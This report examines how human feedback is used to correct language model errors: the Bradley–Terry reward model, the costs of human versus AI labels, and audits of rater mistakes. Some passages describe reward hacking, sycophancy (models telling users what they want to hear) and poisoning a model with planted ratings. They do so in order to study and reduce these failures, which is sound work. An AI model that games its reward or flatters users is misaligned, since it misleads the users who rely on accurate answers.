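# Reliability of human feedback for correcting language model errors at scale: cost, rating quality and manipulation

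## How human ratings are used to correct a language model

A large language model is a program that continues text one word or piece of a word at a time. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on these models. A model trained only on internet text makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further, partly on people's opinions of its answers. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to score well on a reward learned from human labels. Developers turned to RLHF because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can pick the better of two answers. RLHF is now one of several training stages. For mathematics and code, developers also train models on tasks where a program can check the result. No such program exists for most of what people ask a chatbot, so the quality of the correction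 depends on the quality of the human judgements.

Suppose a user pastes her lease into a chatbot and asks how much notice she must give before moving out. Clause 14 requires two months, but the model's answer is one month.

### Collecting the rating

If the user spots the mistake, she may click the thumbs-down under the answer. This is an explicit rating, a deliberate judgement by a user, as is a thumbs-up or a heart. When a Claude user clicks either thumb, Anthropic stores the entire conversation for up to five years, detaches it from her user ID and may train models on it. According to Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training*, the company may also train on chats without a click if the user has allowed it or if it has flagged the conversation for safety review.

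She may also ignore the buttons and type "No, look at clause 14". Her message is implicit feedback, meaning what a user's next message or action suggests about an answer. It can give the developer more information than a click. In an example from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a user complains "I said YES or NO only", which shows the developer both that the answer failed and what a better one would look like. But follow-ups are hard to interpret. *UPSHIFT* (2026) assumes only that users who step in are, on average, trying to get a more satisfying answer, and acknowledges that a given message may simply move the task along. A user might write "Now draft the letter to my landlord" after a right answer, or after a wrong one without noticing the error. In *Learning through Discernment* (2026), the instructions for scoring users' reactions treat sarcasm, hedging, silence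 and thanks for the effort as no clear verdict.

Developers also pay raters to judge or rewrite model answers under written guidelines. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, OpenAI's early demonstration of RLHF on a general assistant. The team hired about 40 contractors, chose them with a screening test and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Paid raters will judge answers that no user rated, but they did not write the prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues warn that a rater's reading of a request may differ from what the user meant. For example, a rater who gets the lease question has to find clause 14 in an unfamiliar document.

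### Noticing, comparing, supplying

The thumbs-down is a yes/no label on a single answer. It shows that somebody objected to something in the answer, but at this point the developer cannot tell whether it gave the wrong notice period or had an irritating tone.

A preference pair is two answers to one prompt, with a label saying which a rater preferred. Developers usually get one by having the model answer the same prompt several times and asking a rater to choose. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that the method relies on comparisons because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Chatbot companies sometimes ask users to choose between two answers shown side by side. Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank between four and nine answers at a time, because one ranking yields many pairs, six from four answers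 and 36 from nine. Pairs from the same ranking are not separate pieces of evidence, though. When the team shuffled all the pairs together as if they were, the model trained on them overfitted, meaning it fitted its examples too closely to do well on new ones. The team fixed this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt together.

A comparison also records only which of two answers the rater judged better. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternative. Suppose one answer gives the notice period as one month and the other as three weeks, and both are wrong but one month is closer. A rater who picks one month has done her job properly, even though the pair doesn't include the right answer.

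Somebody has to supply the correct answer before a language model can be trained on it. InstructGPT's raters wrote example answers for a set of about 13,000 prompts, and the developers trained the model to imitate them before any ranking began. A user who types "two months, not one" supplies the crucial fact for free, but someone must still check that the model used it correctly. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), annotators read the user's criticism and the revised answer, then decided whether the revision addressed the criticism.

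### Training the reward model

During training, a language model writes far more answers than people could read. Developers therefore use human labels to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers. They then train the language model to write answers that score highly. The reward model is usually itself a language model, with an added final layer that outputs the score as a single number.

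The link between scores and human choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The predicted chance that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it. The chance is 50% when the scores are equal and 80% for an answer that scores 1.39 higher.

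Training runs the formula backwards. The developer knows which answer the rater chose and looks for scores that make the choice probable, by minimising this loss, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected)

Suppose the rater chose the two-month answer. If the reward model scores both answers equally, the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the two-month answer scores two points higher than the other, and rises to 2.13 if it scores two points lower. Each training step adjusts the reward model's internal numbers to reduce the average loss. Pairs whose labels contradict the current scores have the largest effect on this adjustment, which helps correct wrong scores but does harm when the label itself is wrong.

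This loss doesn't measure whether an answer is true. The reward model may come to favour answers that agree with the document if raters chose the two-month answer because they checked clause 14, or answers with tidy paragraphs if that was why they chose it. Ouyang and colleagues found that what the reward model learns carries over to other people. They split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models' accuracy was modest, but it was only slightly lower for the new group, at 69.6% of choices predicted correctly, than for the raters they had trained on, at 72.4%.

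### Changing the language model

The language model then answers a large number of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. If the correction works, the model becomes somewhat more likely to follow the document it is given, both for this lease and for new ones, even though nobody edits the original reply.

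The reward model only approximates what people want, so a language model trained hard enough against it will learn to give answers that score well without doing what the reward was meant to measure. This is called reward hacking. To limit it, developers reduce the reward by a KL penalty, which grows as the language model moves further from its starting point.

Some methods work without the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the language model itself, scoring each answer by how much more likely the model is to produce it now than before training. Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) learns from yes/no labels on single answers, so it can use a thumbs-down without a second answer for comparison.

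Human ratings are one of several signals used to train a commercial chatbot. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes reward signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the company's written rules for its models, and whether users like the answers. The weight given to each signal matters as much as the choice of signals, because other signals can outweigh a user's valid complaint about an answer.

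### Testing the result

Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. Raters preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time. On tasks like the lease question, where everything in the answer should come from a text the user supplies, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases and GPT-3 in 41%. This is evidence that human ratings can remove factual errors in bulk and on documents the raters never saw, although about half of the errors remained.

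In 2025, OpenAI described a broader set of checks before a ChatGPT update. It ran automated test sets, had staff experts talk to the new model at length, and ran safety tests. Finally, it tried the model on a small number of users and compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. When the same kind of rating is used to both train and grade the model, a fault in the ratings can go unnoticed in testing as easily as it did in training.

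### When the ratings are wrong

We have so far assumed that the label is right. Labels can go wrong in three ways, and collecting more labels has quite a different effect on each.

Random error consists of mistakes that point in no particular direction and average out with more labels: a rater misclicks, or loses concentration late in a shift. The standard model supposes that each label flips with the same probability e. Let p be the share of raters who truly prefer answer A. A label for A then comes either from someone who prefers A and recorded it correctly, or from someone who prefers B and slipped:

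observed share = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

With p = 0.8 and e = 0.2, the observed share is 0.68. A still wins, but its Bradley–Terry lead shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75. As long as e is below one half, random flips move every comparison towards a tie but never reverse it. When e is one half, the labels are pure noise. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.05 to 0.2 as the usual range for e.

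Flips increase the number of labels a developer needs. They shrink a preference's distance from 50% by the factor 1 − 2e, and the number of labels needed to detect a small distance grows with the inverse of its square. Close comparisons therefore need roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels, or about 2.8 times as many at e = 0.2. If 55% of raters truly prefer A, about 400 labels without flips put that lead two standard errors clear of a tie. Flips at e = 0.2 reduce the 55% to 53%, and the same confidence then takes about 1,100 labels. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, prove a similar result for a simplified language model trained with a version of DPO that corrects for flips. The bound on the model's error grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2e) and shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of labels. Their correction needs an estimate of e, which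 in practice means trying several values. Using a single flip rate is a simplification, since raters disagree more over close pairs than over clear ones, so *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) also tests noise that falls mostly on close pairs.

Systematic error is a mistake that many raters share. Suppose half the labels on lease questions come from raters who never open the lease and lean towards the shorter, more soothing reply, which is wrong, and that this lowers their chance of choosing the right answer by 20 percentage points. If the right answer would otherwise have won 55% of the labels, it now wins 45%. With 100 labels, the standard error is five points, so the developer might still attribute the result to chance. With 10,000, it is half a point, and the developer becomes confident in the wrong answer. In general, if the right answer would otherwise win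 a share p of the labels, and a fraction f of labels carries a shift δ, its expected share is p + fδ, regardless of how many labels are collected.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, use this algebra to work out what would happen if stressful working conditions biased raters' choices. They have no measurements of such a bias and their numbers are illustrative, but the arithmetic holds for any bias that raters share. If raters choose one answer 53% of the time instead of 50%, its reward is only 0.12 higher than the other answer's. Training then multiplies the odds of that answer by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the KL penalty. With λ at 0.1, the odds more than triple. They also show that shared conditions reduce the amount of independent information in the ratings. For example, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1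 inside each group, give only as much information as about 48 independent raters. This makes estimates less precise but does not cause the bias, so fixing it would not remove the bias.

There is better evidence that raters share a leaning towards agreement. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests, as when the tenant writes "I think it's one month" and the model goes along. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that if raters lean this way on average, as the paper defines it, the reward will too, even with unlimited data. They then took factual questions in which the user either suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's first reply, generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement earned the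 higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Choosing the top-scoring reply from ever larger batches made sycophancy more common on those prompts and rarer on the others, so optimisation can amplify raters' good judgement as well as their bias. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, because she may share the misconception she is rating. If so, independent paid raters would be less prone to this bias than users rating answers to their own prompts.

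A planted rating is a dishonest rating given to change a model or a ranking. Unlike a shared bias, it is aimed at a question its author chooses. If 50 honest raters split 40 to 10 in favour of the right answer to an obscure question, 31 planted ratings reverse the result, but they would barely move the overall average in a dataset of a million labels. Planted ratings are one form of poisoning, which means changing a model's behaviour by placing chosen examples or labels in its training data. More honest labels help against them only if those labels are for the questions the attacker picked.

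## What human labels cost compared with machine labels

Collecting more labels averages out random error but costs more. Lambert puts the price of one human preference at between $1 and more than $10. The same judgement from a language model, known as AI feedback, costs less than a cent. Lambert adds that human labels are noisier but less biased than AI labels. The cheaper AI labels therefore contain relatively more systematic error, which buying more of them doesn't remove.

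### What the price pays for

The price of a human label depends largely on how long the judgement takes. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), people recruited through the platform Prolific labelled TikTok comments for hate speech. Labelling 5,000 comments cost $416, or 8.3 cents each. At the study's pay rate of £9 (about $12) an hour, that pays for about 25 seconds of work per comment. GPT-5.2 labelled the comments for a tenth of a cent each.

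A preference pair takes longer because the rater has to read two answers and should check them. At $12 an hour, $1.30 pays for six and a half minutes, which might be enough to find a clause in a short lease. If the question needs a lawyer who charges $150 an hour, ten minutes costs $25.

The gap between human and machine prices used to be smaller. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), a Google paper, estimated $0.67 per human label and $0.06 per AI label. The human figure assumed a 304-word example and Google Cloud's price for classifying text, about 11 cents per 50 words. The paper acknowledged that this left out costs such as training the annotators. Machine labels soon became much cheaper. *HRLAIF* (2024) put the cost of having three people label one pair of answers at ¥6.3, and the cost of having GPT-3.5 label all 36 pairs from nine answers to a prompt at ¥0.32. People who checked samples of the AI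 labels found them significantly less accurate on problem-solving prompts than on open questions.

The price per label also leaves out most of the work around it. Lambert says a small contract with a labelling company costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks. The buyer writes detailed instructions, books raters with scarce skills such as mathematics weeks ahead, and uses the first batches to find out what the raters have misunderstood, discarding more of these than of later batches. If the buyer discards a quarter of all labels, a $1.30 label really costs $1.73. Labels work best on answers from the model being trained or a closely related one, so a new model may need new labels. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data that was never used in a final model. The survey *Multilingual Large Language Models* (2024) cites an estimate that Meta spent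 about $8 million on the preference labels for Llama 2, its 2023 model.

### What the same budget buys

Cheap labels are useful only if they train a good model. Most earlier comparisons used equal numbers of human and AI labels, which ignores the price difference. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, compared them at equal budgets instead. They trained three small open models (Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) on each of two tasks, answering helpfully and summarising Reddit posts. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred answers, then trained it on the preference pairs with DPO.

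The human pairs came from public datasets. For helpfulness, the team used Anthropic's HH dataset; HelpSteer3, in which annotators compared chatbot answers under explicit guidelines; and SHP, which infers preferences from Reddit votes. For summaries, it used OpenAI's TL;DR comparisons. Language models wrote and labeled the synthetic pairs. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote the prompts and two answers to each. A larger model, Qwen-3-32B, then compared the two answers 32 times, with their order shuffled, and the majority vote became the label.

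The team priced a human pair at $1.30 by dividing the crowdworkers' pay for a 2022 red-teaming dataset, at least $60,000, by the number of samples. In red teaming, people try to provoke a model into harmful answers, which is different work from comparing two replies. The figure excludes the cost of recruiting, training and checking workers, and any extra pay for experts. A synthetic pair cost $0.0102 for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summaries, almost all of it for the 32 votes. A single helpfulness vote cost about $0.0003.

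At these prices, $1,000 buys 769 human pairs, about 98,000 synthetic helpfulness pairs or about 51,500 synthetic summary pairs. The team tested budgets of $100, $200, $300, $400 and $1,000, and added a $13,000 budget for human data because the smaller budgets bought so few human pairs. Another language model, gpt-oss-20b, compared each trained model's answers with reference answers on 2,048 test prompts. The win rate is the share of prompts on which gpt-oss-20b preferred the trained model's answer.

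Synthetic data improved helpfulness most within the first few hundred dollars, and the gains then levelled off. Olmo-3-7B reached a win rate of 87.6% but fell to 79.4% at $1,000, while the share of its answers that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Models trained on HelpSteer3 stayed close to their untrained level up to $1,000. At $13,000, they beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo. No human source beat synthetic data at the same budget. Training on SHP left all three models below their untrained level, perhaps because Reddit votes reward humour and visibility as well as helpfulness.

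Human data did worse on summaries. Llama-3.1-8B reached 72% with synthetic data and only 59% with $13,000 of human data. For Qwen-2.5-7B, small amounts of human data did active harm:

| Budget | Human pairs | Synthetic pairs for the same money | Qwen's win rate after training on the human pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | 0 | 41% |
| $100 | 76 | 5,200 | 33% |
| $200 | 153 | 10,300 | 23% |
| $300 | 230 | 15,500 | 20% |
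| $400 | 307 | 20,600 | 21% |
| $1,000 | 769 | 51,500 | 28% |
| $3,900 | 3,000 | not tested | 31% |
| $7,800 | 6,000 | not tested | 42% |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested | 52% |
| $15,600 | 12,000 | not tested | 53% |

Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a few hundred examples disrupted a skill Qwen already had, and that rebuilding it took thousands more. Even with $15,600 of data, Qwen performed well below the level it reached with a few hundred dollars of synthetic data.

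The $1.30 price per human pair is an estimate, so the team redrew its curves for prices from $1.00 to $1.60, and the ordering did not change. Those prices cover only the bottom of Lambert's price range, but a higher human price would favour synthetic data even more. Human labels would have to become far cheaper to reverse the ordering. On helpfulness, it took 10,000 human pairs to overtake synthetic data that cost a few hundred dollars. Human pairs would have to cost four cents each for 10,000 of them to cost $400.

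### A language model as examiner

These results depend on gpt-oss-20b's judgement. To check it, two of the researchers each graded the same 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, they agreed with each other 80% of the time, and the model agreed with one of them 72% of the time and the other 76%. On summaries, they agreed with each other only 60% of the time, and the model agreed with one 78% of the time and the other 66%. The model did about as well as a second person would. However, with only 50 comparisons per task, the standard error is about seven percentage points, and the researchers' 60% agreement on summaries is not far above chance.

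The examiner could also favour the same kinds of answers as the model that labelled the synthetic pairs. For summaries, it was instructed to prefer a shorter, well-formed summary to one that repeated passages or was longer than the post. Models trained on synthetic data wrote 92 tokens (words or pieces of words) on average, compared with 213 for those trained on human data, so brevity may explain part of the gap. It is a weaker explanation for the helpfulness results, because language models acting as judges tend to favour long answers, yet the models trained on synthetic data still won with much shorter ones.

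The win rate doesn't count errors, which matters more for correcting them. The three models began as raw text predictors, and two could hardly summarise. They had to learn how an assistant writes and when to stop, and the synthetic pairs contained answers from a model that had already learned this. The experiment is good evidence that a few hundred dollars can teach such a model to behave like an assistant. Correcting a finished chatbot that writes fluently but misreads clause 14 is a different problem. Banerjee and colleagues also caution that larger models may respond differently. They recommend starting with synthetic data and keeping human labels for cases where the higher performance they make possible justifies the cost.

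### Sending people only the doubtful pairs

Banerjee and colleagues also tried splitting $13,000 between the two sources. Mixed data did worse than the better of the two pure sources in nearly every case. They did not choose which pairs people would label, though, and a human label is worth most where the AI label is wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, developed a way to look for those pairs:

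1. A language model, GPT-4o in the main test, labels every pair.
2. The developer trains a reward model on these labels. For each pair, it then subtracts the score of the rejected answer from the score of the chosen one.
3. A large positive difference means that the label fits the pattern in the rest of the data. A difference near zero means that the reward model found no clear reason for the label, and a strongly negative one means that the label contradicts the pattern.
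4. The developer flips the most negative labels automatically and sends the next most doubtful pairs to people.
5. A new reward model learns from the human labels, each counted several times, and from the AI labels that look safest. The cycle then repeats.

Xu and colleagues tested this method on a random quarter of each dataset. In each round, people labelled 4% of that quarter, or 1% of the whole dataset. On Anthropic's HH data, GPT-4o's labels were 74.7% accurate. After people had labelled 6% of the data, the reward model's accuracy on new pairs was 89.6%. On the TL;DR data, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0% after people had labelled 7%. Choosing which pairs people labelled raised accuracy about 16 times as much per human label on HH, and five times as much on TL;DR, as having them label the same number of random pairs. Without human labels, repeated retraining brought almost no improvement.

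The team then used the final reward model to label the full dataset and trained a language model on the result. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared that model's answers with those of the model it started from:

| Labels used for training | Win rate, HH | Win rate, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o plus people on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People on every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

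At $1.30 a pair, human labels for all 161,000 HH pairs would cost about $209,000, and labels for 6% of them about $12,600. Targeted labelling performed slightly better than full human labelling for roughly a sixteenth of the rater cost.

The experiment collected no new human labels, however. Xu and colleagues took the "human" labels from the public datasets and changed many of them before using them. They trained a reward model on all the original human labels, then flipped the labels that differed from its predictions. This reversed 25% of the labels in HH and 20% in TL;DR, and the experiment used the result as ground truth throughout. They flipped labels because both datasets contain many mistaken ones, which tend to be among the hard pairs that RLTHF sends to people, so the errors would spread from round to round. The changed labels also trained a better model than the originals did, with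 a win rate of 55.7% against 51.0% on HH. But using a reward model to change the ground truth favours RLTHF, which is itself built around a reward model. Real raters would make mistakes on the hard pairs, so the 6–7% figure is probably optimistic.

*HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method that also guarantees a limit on the error rate. The method sends each item to a fast language model, a slower reasoning model or a human expert, depending on how uncertain the label is. The developer sets a maximum error rate, and the method chooses the two uncertainty cut-offs between these routes so that the labels stay within that limit with high probability. On standard benchmarks, this cut labelling costs by 78.5%. The guarantee applies to the average error, so the labels can meet the limit overall and still be wrong about one topic most of the time.

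### Spending on experts

AI developers still spend heavily on human judgement, much of it from experts. Mercor, founded in 2023, supplies them with contractors, often specialists in fields such as software engineering, law and medicine. The Information describes the contractors' work as rating a model's answers or teaching it a better approach. According to its July 2026 report *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, which is based on financial documents, Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of that revenue came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Mercor's top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

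The same report put Mercor's annualised revenue for June at $2 billion, according to a Chinese-language summary by 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. Annualised revenue is usually one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so Mercor took in about $167 million that month. This is gross revenue, about two thirds of which goes to contractors. Their share for the first half of the year was roughly $410 million. In November, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that investors had put in another $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion.

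We can't work out a price per label from these totals, because Mercor also sells model evaluations and other training data. The totals do suggest that customers pay Mercor about $1.50 for every dollar its contractors earn. At that rate, the $1.30 that Banerjee and colleagues allowed for a rater's pay would cost the buyer about $1.95.

### The cost of finding one error

None of these prices tells a developer what it costs to find a mistake. Suppose a company has raters check ordinary chatbot answers, most of which are correct. Then

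cost per error found = (raters per answer × price per rating) / (error rate × detection rate)

The cost of finding one error is the cost of checking one answer divided by the chance that the check finds an error. Three raters at $1.30 each cost $3.90 per answer. If 2% of answers are wrong and the raters catch half of those, they find one error in every 100 answers, which costs $390 per error found. Checking a million answers this way would cost $3.9 million and miss 10,000 of the 20,000 errors.

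The result changes a great deal with the assumptions, all of which are illustrative:

| Who checks | Share of answers wrong | Share of errors caught | Cost per error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three raters at $1.30 | 2% | 50% | $390 |
| Three raters at $1.30 | 0.2% | 50% | $3,900 |
| Three raters at $1.30 | 2% | 5% | $3,900 |
| Three experts at $10 | 2% | 80% | $1,875 |
| AI judge at $0.0102 | 2% | 50% | $1.02 |

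Errors cost more to find as a model improves. If it makes a tenth as many mistakes, each one costs ten times as much to find at the same price per rating. Hiring experts is poor value for errors that ordinary raters catch half the time, but it is cheaper for errors that ordinary raters nearly always miss.

Hiring more raters per answer doesn't always raise the detection rate. Suppose three raters work independently and the majority decides. If each has a 50% chance of spotting an error, so does the panel. If each has only a 30% chance, the panel's chance is 22%, because at least two of the three must notice the error. The developer would then pay three times as much as for a single rater and find fewer errors, but it would also get fewer false alarms. If each rater wrongly flags 5% of correct answers, the panel wrongly flags 0.7%.

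False alarms matter because correct answers are so much more common than wrong ones. Let a be the share of correct answers that the raters flag by mistake, and suppose that an expert reviews every flagged answer at a cost of v. Then

cost per confirmed error = [cost of checking one answer + v × (error rate × detection rate + (1 − error rate) × a)] / (error rate × detection rate)

If the $3.90 panel wrongly flags 5% of correct answers and each flagged answer gets a $10 review, each confirmed error costs $449 instead of $390. In every 1,000 answers, the panel flags ten wrong answers and 49 correct ones. If only 0.2% of answers are wrong, it flags one wrong answer and about 50 correct ones. The review adds little to the cost, but without it, the model would be trained on about 50 mistaken flags for every valid one at that error rate.

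These figures count each error separately, but if the model makes the same mistake on many leases, training on one well-chosen example may help to fix them all. Xu and colleagues saw such an effect when their reward model improved on pairs similar to the ones people had labelled. Whether $390 is cheap or expensive for an error therefore depends on how many others its correction prevents.

The AI judge in the table finds an error for about a dollar, so it makes sense to use it first. In a million answers, it would find 10,000 of the 20,000 errors for about $10,200. It would miss some of the rest every time. If a judge model always skips clause 14, for example, no number of cheap labels will find the error there. Running the same model again helps only with the mistakes it makes at random. In the experiment by Banerjee and colleagues, an average of 92% of the judge's 32 votes on a helpfulness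 pair agreed with the majority, so most of the extra votes repeated the same judgment.

Once the AI judge has cut the error rate from 2% to 1%, each remaining error costs $780 for people to find, and more if the remaining errors are hard for people too. Targeting the human checks doesn't reliably help, because RLTHF sends people the pairs on which the AI's labels conflict. If the AI makes the same mistake every time, its labels agree and the reward model learns to score the wrong answer highly. Those pairs then rank among the most trustworthy, a range in which Xu and colleagues had people check less than 0.1% of the data. Finding such an error takes either random human checks at full price or an outside hint, such as a complaint from the tenant. Even then, a person may have to judge the revised answer, because AI judges can fail to notice that it corrects the mistake.

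## Errors and inconsistency in paid raters' preference data

The cost of finding an error depends on how often raters notice one. Researchers have tested published preference data by relabelling the same pairs, checking whether the preferred answers are correct, looking for raters who contradict themselves, and testing whether the labels train a useful reward model. These audits measure different things, and a high rate of disagreement doesn't always mean that raters made mistakes.

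### Labelling the same pairs again

To build Anthropic's HH dataset, crowdworkers talked to early versions of the company's assistant and chose the better of two replies. Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, drew 160 of these pairs at random, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. Three members of their laboratory relabelled each pair by majority vote. The crowdworkers had to pick one reply, but the reviewers could also answer that both were good or both were bad.

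The reviewers preferred the reply that the crowdworker had rejected in 25% of the pairs, and found both replies bad in another 25%. With 160 pairs, each figure has a 95% margin of error of about seven percentage points. Xu and colleagues, who used a reward model instead of human reviewers, also reversed 25% of HH labels, though not necessarily on the same kinds of pairs.

A 25% reversal rate is not a 25% error rate. The reviewers were specialists from a single group and may share tastes that the crowdworkers don't. They also disagreed with one another. Yeh and colleagues used the reviewers' notes to sort the causes of unreliable labels into six types:

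| Cause | Example from the data | Share of pairs on which reviewers disagreed | Share of pairs with two bad replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear mistake | A user who has heard about board games asks for other date ideas, and the crowdworker chose the reply about board games | 2% | 0% |
| Matter of taste, or missing context | Legoland or shopping on a trip to San Diego | 28% | 0% |
| Different criteria | A quick answer, or a question about what the user needs | 29% | 25% |
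| Different thresholds | One person finds a weak answer slightly useful, another finds it useless | 37% | 0% |
| Both replies harmful | Both replies help to plan a burglary | 0% | 39% |
| Both replies wrong or irrelevant | Neither reply understands the user's joke | 4% | 36% |

The 2% figure for clear mistakes covers only pairs on which the reviewers disagreed. All three reviewers would usually spot a clear mistake, so most pairs with one should be among the 25% whose labels they reversed. Yeh and colleagues don't break down that 25%, so we can't tell from the audit how many of the reversed labels were clear mistakes.

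The pairs with two bad replies are a separate problem, because even a careful crowdworker can't give a useful label when she has to choose between two burglary plans. Yeh and colleagues recommend adding "both are good" and "both are bad" to the options.

### What an agreement score measures

The reviewers' agreement with one another came to 0.46 on a scale called kappa, which researchers conventionally describe as moderate. Cohen's kappa, the version for two raters, corrects for the agreement that would occur by luck:

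κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each choose answer A half the time and answer B the other half. If they chose at random, they would agree on 50% of pairs. If they actually agree on 73%, then κ = (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.46, which means their agreement is 46% of the way from chance to perfect.

Yeh and colleagues used Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for three or more raters. Their reviewers chose from four options, which makes agreement by chance less likely. If they used all four equally often, a kappa of 0.46 would mean that two reviewers agreed on about 60% of pairs.

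Correcting for chance agreement is especially important when one label is rare. Two raters who each flag a random 5% of answers as wrong will agree on 90.5% of answers, mostly because neither flags them, but their kappa will be zero.

When errors are purely random, a developer can also use kappa to work out how many extra labels it needs. Suppose every pair has a right choice, which is A as often as B, and each rater independently gets it wrong with probability e. Then κ = (1 − 2e)². Random errors multiply the number of labels needed for a close comparison by 1/(1 − 2e)², which equals 1/κ. At a kappa of 0.46, the developer needs about 2.2 times as many labels as it would with error-free raters.

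However, two values of e produce that kappa. The raters may both be right 84% of the time or both be wrong 84% of the time, and agreement alone can't distinguish these cases. Two raters who never open the lease and always choose the shorter reply will agree perfectly, even if that reply contradicts clause 14 every time.

### Wrong answers that raters preferred

In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o to pick out mathematics questions from the HH data, drew 50 at random and had three annotators check the answers that crowdworkers had chosen. Over 40% of the chosen answers were wrong, including one where a crowdworker preferred 3.16 to 3 as the square root of 9.

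But a rater may choose a wrong answer because neither reply gives the correct one. In another pair, the user asks for z in the equation 23z + 3 = 10. The chosen reply gives 0.7 and the rejected one 2.6. The correct value is about 0.30, so the crowdworker picked the closer of two wrong answers. In a third pair, neither reply says what 27 + 10 is. Góral and colleagues don't report how many of the wrong answers had a correct alternative, so their figure measures the quality of the dataset more than the skill of its raters.

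The figure is also rough, since with 50 questions the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 56%. Arithmetic was a weak point of early assistants, so the result can't be extended to the rest of the dataset, let alone to current models. But the effect on the model trained on these pairs is the same regardless of who was at fault.

People often pick one of two options even when both are wrong. Góral and colleagues gave 50 volunteers 30 simple additions with two options each, and in three of them both options were wrong. The volunteers typed their answers into a text box, so they could have objected or written the correct sum. Fourteen of them did neither, according to the paper, although its average score doesn't quite fit that count. For Llama 3.1, Meta dealt with this problem by letting annotators supply their own answer when neither option was good enough.

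### Raters who contradict themselves

Another test is to compare a rater's answers with her own earlier ones, because differences in taste between people can't explain why one person changes her mind. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some ratings reflect no real preference, since people will give a score when asked for one. They looked for contradictions in two public datasets. In PRISM, 1,500 participants from 75 countries scored chatbot answers. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored prompts from 0 to 100 for harmfulness.

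The team used a program to find similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores were at least 15 points apart. The median PRISM participant was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs, and the median PluriHarms participant on 36.7%.

Those rates are evidence of unstable opinions only if people rated nearly the same thing twice. In PRISM, they often didn't, because the program compared the prompts while participants were scoring the answers. Of 136 inconsistent pairs the team examined, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical answers. In the other 70 pairs with identical prompts, a person gave different scores to different answers, as raters are supposed to do.

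A check in the paper's appendix also suggests that unstable opinions were not the main cause of the inconsistency. If they were, the inconsistency rate should have fallen as the prompts became more alike, but it was 54.0% when the program accepted loosely similar prompts and 54.8% when it required identical ones. The paper's overall rates for PRISM also differ widely at the same similarity threshold. The main text reports 136 of 683 pairs (20%), while the appendix reports 24,138 of 43,933 (55%). The 56.4% median seems to come from the larger set.

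The best evidence from PRISM is a set of 44 cases in which one person gave different scores to the same answer, from the same model, to the same prompt. The two scores differed by 35 points on average and by as much as 90. One person scored the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. An accurate answer about burying a geocache received both 89 and 15 from one rater. These cases show that raters can contradict themselves badly, but not how often they do, because the team selected them for being inconsistent and didn't count the identical answers that received similar scores. Eighteen of the 44 were greetings and other small talk, where a bad label does little harm, and eight concerned factual questions.

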